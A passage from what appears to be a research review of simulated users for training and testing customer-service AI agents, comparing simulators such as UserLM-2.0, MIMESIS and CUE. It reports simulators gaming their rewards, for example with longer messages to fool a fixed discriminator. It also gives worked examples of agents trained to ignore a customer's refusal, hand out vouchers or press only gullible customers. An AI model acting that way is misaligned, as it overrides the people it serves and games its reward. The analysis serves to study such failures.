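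The researchers propose this kind of test as a practical substitute for testing with people. It ranked the three assistants from the human study plausibly but greatly overstated one of the gains. The assistant trained with the simplest role-played user scored about 12 points above the untrained one with both fine-tuned users, but people had no preference between the two assistants. One possible reason is that the judges that scored the test also supplied the training reward, so the assistant may have learned what those judges like, which testing with a held-out simulator can't detect.

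The study offers little direct evidence about leniency, because open chat has no price limit to give up and no service rules to break. The reward also came from model judges, not from the user's approval. The fine-tuned user was somewhat harder to satisfy. The untrained assistant scored 60.9 with it and 63.3 with the role-played user that used the same opening messages. The researchers trained each assistant only once per simulator, so the confidence intervals don't cover variation between training runs.

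They also point out that the fine-tuned user learned from replies by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so its reactions may become unrealistic as longer training moves the assistant away from conversations like those. Starting from the middle of a real conversation and simulating only a few turns would limit this problem but give the assistant less practice with questions that help later in the conversation.

### Rewarding simulators for staying on task

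Imitation teaches a simulator to write a plausible next message, but doesn't check whether the conversation as a whole covers the goal. Mehri and colleagues tackled this forgetting by tracking the status of each part of the goal. Gul and colleagues instead trained their fine-tuned simulator further with GRPO, using the reward

$$r = r_{\text{quality}}\,(r_{\text{coverage}} + r_{\text{naturalness}} + r_{\text{termination}})$$

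Quality is 0 if the user copies its instructions, repeats itself or switches roles, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the goal that the user states. Termination adds 0.2 for ending the chat once the user has stated the whole goal and subtracts 0.2 for ending it sooner. Naturalness is 1 if a small discriminator model classifies the user as a real person.

If coverage were the only reward, a simulated user could get full marks by stating its whole goal in its first message. The researchers used the naturalness reward to counteract this. They also gave the simulator a vaguer version of the goal than the judge used, so that paraphrasing its instructions wouldn't earn full coverage.

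The simulator found ways around the naturalness reward too. With a discriminator that stayed fixed, it reached the maximum within 75 steps by writing much longer messages in fewer turns. The researchers solved this by retraining the discriminator every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations. They call the resulting model UserLM-2.0, and count one of its conversations as valid if it passes the quality check, ends with the marker, covers at least 80% of the goal and sounds natural:

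| Simulated user | Goal stated | Ended with the marker | Passed as natural | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 79.7% | 49.8% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| UserLM-8B | 64.2% | 37.5% | 50.2% | 13.0% |
| Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned user | 60.7% | 66.4% | 40.9% | 14.1% |
| UserLM-2.0 before reinforcement learning | 76.0% | 62.5% | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 82.8% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
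| Real users | 96.0% | 100% | 100% | 80.2% |

Only about one in seven conversations from Suh and colleagues' simulator was valid by this standard, yet people preferred the assistant trained with it. A simulator can evidently be useful for training even when many of its conversations are faulty.

The naturalness result for UserLM-2.0 is weaker than it looks. A conversation passes if any one of three detectors classifies it as a real user's. Reinforcement learning raised the simulator's average score on Pangram, a commercial AI detector, from 50.7 to 59.2, but lowered it from 50.7 to 36.1 on a general detector and from 25.3 to 9.4 on the detector trained specifically to recognise each simulator. The simulator became easier to recognise by the last two measures, so it may have learned to avoid general signs of AI writing while developing recognisable patterns of its own.

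The other naturalness rewards that Gul and colleagues tried did worse than having none. Without a naturalness reward, 42.0% of conversations passed, compared with 11.3% with the fixed discriminator and 14.0% or 24.5% with language-model judges, depending on how the judge scored the conversations.

### Rewarding simulators for passing as a particular person

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, used a reward modelled on the Turing test. A judge model sees a person's earlier messages and two replies to the same conversation, one real and one simulated. It gives a score $s$ from 1 (sure that the person wrote the real reply) to 7 (sure that the person wrote the simulated one). The reward is

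$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}$$

The cap at 5 is there because, in early experiments, the simulator learned to write replies that the judge rated as more human than the real ones.

People's judgements suggest that the cap didn't fully solve this. Wang and colleagues asked 360 people to pick out the real reply, a test in which a perfect imitation would fool them half the time. On chat, people chose the simulated reply in 49% of cases after fine-tuning alone and 57% after training with the Turing reward. The researchers treat the increase as an improvement, but people were already about equally likely to choose the fine-tuned simulator's reply as the real one. On Reddit discussions, the reward raised the share from 41% to 50%, which is a clearer gain.

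The study also measured how closely the content of simulated replies matched that of real ones, which comes closer to measuring resistance. A simulated reply that accepts an offer the real customer turned down should score badly. On task-oriented dialogues, the chat-trained simulators scored 0.18 out of 1 with fine-tuning alone and 0.32 with the Turing reward added. The study didn't check whether the simulated customers reached their goals.

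### Teaching users to be difficult

Phan and colleagues trained their simulator, MIMESIS, through imitation and rewards for specific behaviour. Qwen3.5 models first learned from 21.2 million examples of users' messages. They then learned from 2,155 conversations in which people had reported why they wrote each message and what they thought of the reply, which taught the models to write a private thought before each message. Finally, the researchers trained the simulator with GRPO on 24 environments at once, 23 of them from an existing set of simulation tasks.

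In the remaining environment, a customer-support scenario, the simulator had to show one of 13 behaviours, or none in particular in a third of cases. GPT-5.6 had identified these behaviours in the annotated conversations. They include judging an answer by a standard the user never stated, adding requirements after the agent has made progress, refusing to answer a clarifying question, insisting on something the rules forbid, and abandoning a request before it is resolved. The reward was

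$$r = \frac{2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c}{5}$$

where $e$ scores whether the behaviour appeared, $p$ whether it came at a suitable moment, $n$ how natural it was, and $c$ whether the user stayed consistent with the facts and rules of the scenario. The researchers halved the reward when the simulator described its behaviour instead of acting it out, for example by announcing that it was impatient.

This reward makes simulated users difficult but not firm. None of the 13 behaviours is holding to a limit under pressure from the agent, and one is self-contradiction. Consistency with the scenario counts for only a tenth of the reward. If each score runs from 0 to 1, an impatient shopper that snaps at the right moment, sounds natural and then buys the $110 pair could still get a reward of 0.9.

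MIMESIS did behave more like people overall. On a benchmark that compares simulated conversations with real ones, it scored 94.0, against 80.6 for Claude Opus 5, the best of the other models. The gap was wider on how users exchange information (91.3 against 69.5). Phan and colleagues measured a fixed agent's success rate on τ-bench with different simulated users. With every simulator trained to simulate users, the rate was within 10.3 points of the agent's rate with people, while with every ordinary model it was at least 14.9 points off.

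In tests with unfamiliar simulators, agents trained with MIMESIS outperformed those trained with GPT-5.5. The researchers gained a further 1.6 points on average by having another model turn the simulated user's private thoughts into coaching notes, which helped determine which of the agent's words to reinforce in training. Because the notes are based on the simulator's judgement, a simulated user that is privately happy with the wrong headphones could lead to a note that encourages the mistake. The researchers report no tests of these agents with people.

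### Fine-tuned users on τ-bench

The study of τ-bench by Zhou and colleagues is the main evidence against fine-tuning. All four fine-tuned simulators they tested scored lower on the User-Sim Index than Qwen2.5-7B, a small chat model with an ordinary prompt, which scored 69.5. CoSER-8B scored 67.2, UserLM-8B 62.0, HumanLike-7B 59.8 and HumanLM-opinion 46.9. The best prompted model scored 76.0.

UserLM-8B scored higher than GPT-4o on reactions to trouble (80.0 against 72.4) but slightly lower on communication style (30.8 against 31.5), where fine-tuning should help most. It also used words of certainty in 10.6% of its turns, compared with 1.0% for people, so it often sounded as if it were reciting facts.

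Most of this probably comes from the difference between the training data and the task. Suh and colleagues explain that a simulator trained on WildChat has learned to follow a short summary in open conversation, whereas in τ-bench it must follow long, detailed instructions as a customer. The ConvApparel simulator learned from shopping conversations and closely matched people's acceptance of recommendations. Phan and colleagues report that MIMESIS, which had a much broader mix of training data, scored higher than the leading commercial models on an index based on the same benchmark.

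Zhou and colleagues didn't fine-tune a simulator on their own participants' conversations, because they were using them as the test. They wrote a prompt based on what they had learned about people. On 50 tasks, the prompt made GPT-5-mini more human in some respects but lowered its index from 70.9 to 64.6, so human data isn't easy to use through a prompt either.

### A goal written after the conversation

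If a simulator takes the user's intent from a summary of the finished conversation, that summary can include things the user didn't know at the start. Suppose a real shopper with a $100 limit hears about a two-year guarantee and buys a $110 pair of noise-cancelling headphones. The summary might say that the shopper wanted noise-cancelling headphones for about $110. The simulated shopper would then be willing to pay $110 from its first message, and an agent that never mentioned the guarantee would sell the headphones just as easily. If a rude agent drove the real shopper away, the summary might say that the shopper lost interest, and the simulated shopper would leave however polite the new agent was. In both cases, the agent's conduct affects the simulated user less than it would affect a person.

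In the fine-tuning data, the summary includes requests that the real user made only later, and the real opening message leaves them out. The simulator is therefore trained to have a goal without stating it yet, so writing the summary with hindsight doesn't necessarily make the simulator reveal those requests early.

The summary makes the user much more predictable. Perplexity measures roughly how many equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step. Before fine-tuning, Suh and colleagues' models had a perplexity of 7 to 8 on real users' messages. Suh and colleagues say that values for human messages are typically 20 or more, and attribute the difference to the summary. A simulator tested with such summaries can therefore look more accurate than it would be when reacting to a new agent without knowing how the conversation ended. A summary that mentions whether the customer paid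 would also shrink Chen's measure $\Delta$, the gap between errors for non-buyers and buyers, without making the simulator any better at modelling loss of interest.

Some methods rely on hindsight more heavily. In *MUSE*, a simulator for Chinese conversations, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) have a model play the user from a draft profile, compare the result with the real dialogue, and rewrite the profile to remove the differences. Wang and colleagues avoid this hindsight by building each person's profile only from conversations other than the one the simulator has to continue. That suits predicting a person's next reply, but a profile of past habits doesn't show what the person wants today.

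### Sounding human and holding firm

The studies cover the four kinds of leniency unevenly:

| Leniency | Measurement with a fine-tuned simulator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early disclosure | Gul and colleagues: share of the goal stated in the first message | Less front-loading than prompted models, but parts of the goal often never came up |
| Accepting errors | Naous and colleagues: share of real users' criticisms that the simulator also made | Higher than for the prompted version |
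| Yielding | Zhang and colleagues: score for countering manipulation, with UserLM-R1 | Higher than for prompted models, but with no human comparison |
| Silence on broken rules | None | Unknown |

A simulator fine-tuned to imitate people should be about as lenient as the people in its data. WildChat's users were talking to a free chatbot, often with little at stake, and many may have accepted a poor answer because they didn't care enough to argue. A customer who has paid for broken headphones has more reason to keep arguing, and a simulator can't learn that from conversations in which nobody had money to lose.

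The match in success rate between MIMESIS and people on τ-bench doesn't show that its users resist pressure from the agent either. A success rate combines every way a user makes a task easier or harder. A simulated shopper that gives in whenever the agent presses, but omits its order number in some conversations, could produce about the same rate as a careful and stubborn person.

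## How much should a simulated user resist?

A simulated user can also resist too much. If it turns down good answers, hides facts that a person would give when asked, or leaves for no reason, an agent can do everything right and still fail. In training, the agent then learns whatever works on that user, which may mean appeasing it, repeating questions or giving up.

### A shopper who rejects the correct refund

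Suppose the agent in the headphones task checks the shopper's identity, asks about price and features, finds nothing suitable and offers a refund. Under its hidden goal, the shopper should accept, but it says no. The service rules require an explicit yes, so an agent that respects the answer leaves the database unchanged and gets a reward of 0. An agent that issues the refund anyway puts the database in the correct state and gets 1. If one attempt in eight does this, GRPO gives it an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the others about −0.38, which trains the agent to ignore refusals.

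Other kinds of excessive resistance favour different habits:

| What the shopper does | What happens to a careful agent | What the reward favours |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects the refund until the agent promises a $20 voucher | Fails because it promises nothing | Promising vouchers, if a promise leaves the database unchanged |
| States its price limit only when the agent asks a third time | Never learns the limit | Asking every question three times |
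| Rejects everything and never leaves | Always fails | Nothing, or giving up at once if each turn has a cost |
| Leaves at random | Sometimes fails | Shorter conversations |

A simulated user's resistance teaches an agent something useful only if it depends on what the agent does. Random departures reward short conversations, because every extra message gives the user another chance to leave. If a shopper seeking a refund leaves after each of the agent's messages with probability 0.1, an agent that sends five messages before the refund succeeds 59% of the time, while one that skips the identity check and sends four succeeds 66% of the time. A shopper who leaves because the agent keeps pushing is better for training, since the agent can keep that shopper by not pushing.

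Agents already tend to appease difficult customers. Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, tested agents on 2,500 scenarios based on real complaints to companies on X. Agents over-accommodated very aggressive simulated customers, and with passive ones they waited to be told what to do. They also offered compensation before they understood the problem. Qwen3-32B made its first offer in the first turn of 92% of conversations, when it had heard about 19% of the customer's story on average. These agents hadn't trained with hostile users, and such training could strengthen the tendency to appease. Other training can weaken it. After learning from hand-picked conversations and preference pairs, an 8-billion-parameter agent offered about half as much compensation, and the share of customers who left fell from 21.4% to 4.2%. The study has no human agents for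 comparison, so it can't show how much compensation would have been right.

Simulated users can be too difficult without being prompted to be. Phan and colleagues found that their fixed agent did about 15 to 16 percentage points worse with untuned Qwen3.5 models as users than with human users. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) traces such failures to the simulator. With Qwen3-235B as the user, 137 of 500 workflows failed. Half of the user's faults were skipping steps, switching to a fallback too early or doing tasks out of order, and the user stopped early in almost every failed conversation. The assistant chose the right tool 99.98% of the time. An agent trained on these conversations would have lost reward for the user's mistakes.

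### Do agents fail with simulated users as they do with people?

Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, asked whether an agent succeeds and fails on the same tasks, and for the same reasons, with simulated users as with people. They call this outcome calibration. They used 483 of the human conversations that Zhou and colleagues had collected on airline and retail tasks, and changed only the user, keeping the same agent, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort.

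Their own simulator, CUE (short for Calibrated User Embeddings), works in three steps:

1. An encoder reads a finished conversation and compresses the user's behaviour and style into a list of 1,024 numbers.
2. A decoder turns the numbers into up to 15 written instructions, for example to answer an earlier question instead of the latest one.
3. The model playing the user receives these instructions, eight short writing samples from similar conversations and the usual task description.

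The encoder and decoder learned from about 170,000 conversations. For each one, a language model described how the real user's messages differed from replies that four chat models gave at the same points. The training did not use agents' success rates. CUE can replay a particular participant or create an invented user by sampling a new set of numbers.

Besides the overall success rate, the researchers measured whether each replayed conversation had the same outcome as the person's. They also compared the mix of agent errors with people and with simulators, using the total variation distance:

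$$\mathrm{TVD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

Here $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of agent errors of type $k$ with each kind of user, so a value of 0 means the error mixes are identical and 1 means they have no error types in common.

GPT-5.6 Terra labelled the main cause of each failure using the conversation, the task and the success criteria. A researcher reviewed three batches of 100 labels, refined the categories after each batch, and corrected only one label in the last. Of the 16 resulting types of failure, 12 are the agent's fault, three are the simulated user's and one is the test environment's. User faults include inventing a limit and refusing a confirmation that the task requires. In one case, the user approved a change and put the stop marker in the same message, so the conversation ended before the agent could act.

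| User | Model playing the user | Agent's success rate | Share of failures blamed on the user | Success rate without user and environment failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| Benchmark's own prompt | GPT 5.4 Mini | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.81 |
| CUE | GPT 5.4 Mini | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| RealUserSim (profiles drawn from real chats) | GPT 5.4 Mini | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| PPol (personas written by an optimised program) | GPT 5.4 Mini | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
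| Benchmark's own prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| CUE | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| UserLM-8B (fine-tuned) | Its own | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| USP (fine-tuned to follow a profile) | Its own | 0.07 | 0.94 | 0.53 |

The unmodified GPT 5.4 Mini made the tasks too easy by 9 points, while most of the persona-based and fine-tuned simulators made them too hard by more than that. Part of the extra difficulty comes from the underlying model, since Llama 3.1 8B made the tasks much harder even with the ordinary prompt. Much of the rest comes from simulators making mistakes in playing the user. With RealUserSim, leaving out failures that weren't the agent's fault raises the agent's success rate from 0.50 to 0.74, almost the same as with people. Each simulator spoils different conversations, so the last column compares different sets and is only a rough guide.

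Matching the average success rate isn't enough either. When RealUserSim used profiles of people from WildChat instead of profiles of the study's own participants, the agent succeeded 56% of the time, closer to its success rate with people than with any other simulator in the study. But the simulated user was to blame for 59% of the failures, compared with 21% for people. An agent trained with this user would fail at a realistic rate but learn little from most of its failures.

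When both used GPT 5.4 Mini and CUE sampled new users, CUE reproduced the mix of agent errors better than the ordinary prompt (0.18 against 0.24, where lower is better). It was hardly better at predicting which conversations would fail, scoring 0.57 against 0.56 for matching individual outcomes, where 1 is perfect. A simulator that succeeded 70% of the time regardless of what the person had done would score about 0.50.

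The paper's clearest reported success for CUE is with Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, where the agent's success rate was 0.73 with CUE and 0.40 with the ordinary prompt. The 0.40 is probably an error. It is identical, including its confidence interval, to the figure for Llama, and two other figures for the same simulator, the outcome score of 0.56 and the 212 failures it shared with people, fit a success rate of about 0.70 rather than 0.40. If that is the true rate, the ordinary prompt came closer to people than CUE did.

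The share of failures blamed on the user also depends on who assigns the blame. In conversations with human users, Seshadri and colleagues blamed the user for about three times as large a share of failures as Kantharuban and Mueller did. Seshadri and colleagues read the transcripts themselves and tested a weaker agent. Kantharuban and Mueller tested only one agent, so their results can't show whether a simulator would rank several agents correctly, and they trained no agents.

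One of their cases shows why a perfectly firm user isn't realistic. A participant played a customer who had ordered the wrong wireless earbuds and was supposed to swap them for the cheapest water-resistant pair already in the same order, at $232.49. The participant asked only for the cheapest pair with that water resistance, and approved one from the wider catalogue at $226.49. The agent hadn't pressed them to drop the constraint. The ordinary simulator kept to the order in all three runs. CUE made the same mistake as the participant in one run and succeeded in the other two.

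### Is a lower agent score a sign of a better user?

Some researchers count it as a success when their simulator makes an agent do worse. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProfileSim, which plays people in China who receive marketing calls about financial products. The team fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on real calls, then used GRPO to reward it for keeping to its assigned character and topic, following the conversation and sounding like someone on the phone.

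Each simulator then talked to the same agent, built on DeepSeek-R1, and a judge model scored the agent's replies on topics that rarely came up in real calls. The agent averaged 3.49 with ProfileSim and between 4.18 and 4.45 with four general-purpose models as simulators. The paper interprets the lower score as evidence that ProfileSim's callers expose the agent's weaknesses and so are more useful for training.

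This has some merit, because the reward didn't include the agent's score and so didn't train the simulator to make the agent fail. The reward also discouraged arbitrary behaviour. Under its instructions for judging coherence, a caller can refuse a loan and then show interest after hearing about a low rate, but a change of attitude with no cause lowers the score.

But the study gives no score for the agent's replies to real callers on the same topics, so we can't tell whether 3.49 or 4.45 is closer to reality. ProfileSim's messages averaged 11 characters, compared with 45 to 154 for the other models, and only 52% of them expressed the assigned topic, so some low scores may reflect messages that nobody could have answered well. Li and colleagues also didn't train an agent on the conversations, so the conversations' value for training is a prediction.

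Judging simulators only by how often agents fail with them would make USP the best in Kantharuban and Mueller's study, where the agent succeeded with it only 7% of the time. It would also penalise improvements such as *ARGUS*, whose more faithful users made retail agents succeed more often.

How well a simulated user separates good agents from bad ones is a more useful measure than how low the agents score. Suppose a careful headphones agent succeeds 90% of the time with one shopper and a careless agent succeeds 40% of the time. With a second shopper, who rejects nearly everything, both succeed 5% of the time. The second shopper produces lower scores, but those scores don't show which agent is better.

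### Three targets for resistance

How much a simulated user should resist depends on its purpose. A developer could aim for the average real customer, the full spread of real customers, or the hardest customer who is still fair:

| Target | In testing | In training |
|---|---|---|
| Average real user | Estimates the overall success rate after release | Keeps typical rewards realistic, but gives little practice with unusual customers |
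| Spread of real users | Shows which customers the agent fails | Gives varied practice, but can teach an agent to single out easy targets |
| Hardest fair user | Finds weaknesses, but underestimates the overall success rate | Gives practice at refusals and missing information |

A simulator that plays one averaged customer can hide an agent's incentive to press only the customers who yield. In the earlier headphones calculation with an agreement reward, an immediate refund earned 0.40, pressing a firm customer earned 0.19, and pressing a yielding customer who never left earned 0.96. If 10% of customers yield and the rest are firm, pressing everyone earns about 0.27, so an agent that can't tell customers apart does better by offering the refund. Training against the averaged customer would also favour the refund. But an agent that recognises the yielding customers and presses only them, refunding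 the rest, earns about 0.46.

Training on a realistic mix of simulated users can reward the targeting of gullible users that Williams and colleagues observed, unless the reward depends on the outcome instead of the customer's agreement. The same mix is useful in testing because developers can compare how the agent treats each group.

Reproducing the range of real users is difficult. Kantharuban and Mueller compared simulated users with 5,284 conversations from PRISM, a study of chatbot users from varied backgrounds. By a measure of writing style, 81% of the CUE simulator's conversations had a close human match, but only 69% of the human conversations had a close match among CUE's. A simulator can therefore produce realistic individual users and still leave out part of the population. Because the measure compares style, it doesn't show whether the simulator includes the right number of customers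 who argue or walk out.

Designing the hardest user that is still fair requires a definition of fairness. The headphones shopper could reasonably be called fair if it answers clear questions about anything it knows, refuses only for reasons in its hidden goal, accepts the correct refund when the agent offers it properly, and leaves only because of something the agent did. Phan and colleagues include some of these constraints. Their simulated customer can withhold only information it actually has, and can demand something impossible only if the demand conflicts with a written rule. Shim and colleagues also required their non-collaborative users to reveal their whole goal eventually.

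Developers can check whether a simulated user is fair by running it against a scripted agent that does everything right. If the script often fails, either the user or the task is unfair. Developers need to repeat the check whenever they change the model playing the user. *OccuBench* (2026) gives the same advice for simulated workplaces, where agents with correct plans failed because the simulator sometimes invented rules or dropped people from a list.

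They also need a rule for blame. *RealCLI* (2026), an evaluation of command-line agents that work with people, blames the simulated user if it refuses, goes off script or ends the conversation while the agent is still responding, but not if the agent crashes or never gives the user a turn. It also blames the user when an agent makes a mistake because the user approved it. That is sensible for a test of the agent's ability, but real customers approve mistakes too, as the earbud buyer did. An agent that always relies on approval will repeat those mistakes after release.

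Training can include more fair but difficult customers than an agent would meet in reality, because an agent that meets a firm refusal once in a hundred conversations gets little practice with it. After Shim and colleagues trained agents on difficult users, the agents also did better with cooperative ones, although they learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning. With reinforcement learning, the reward needs to depend on what the agent promised as well as on the final database, or the extra angry customers could teach the agent to hand out vouchers.
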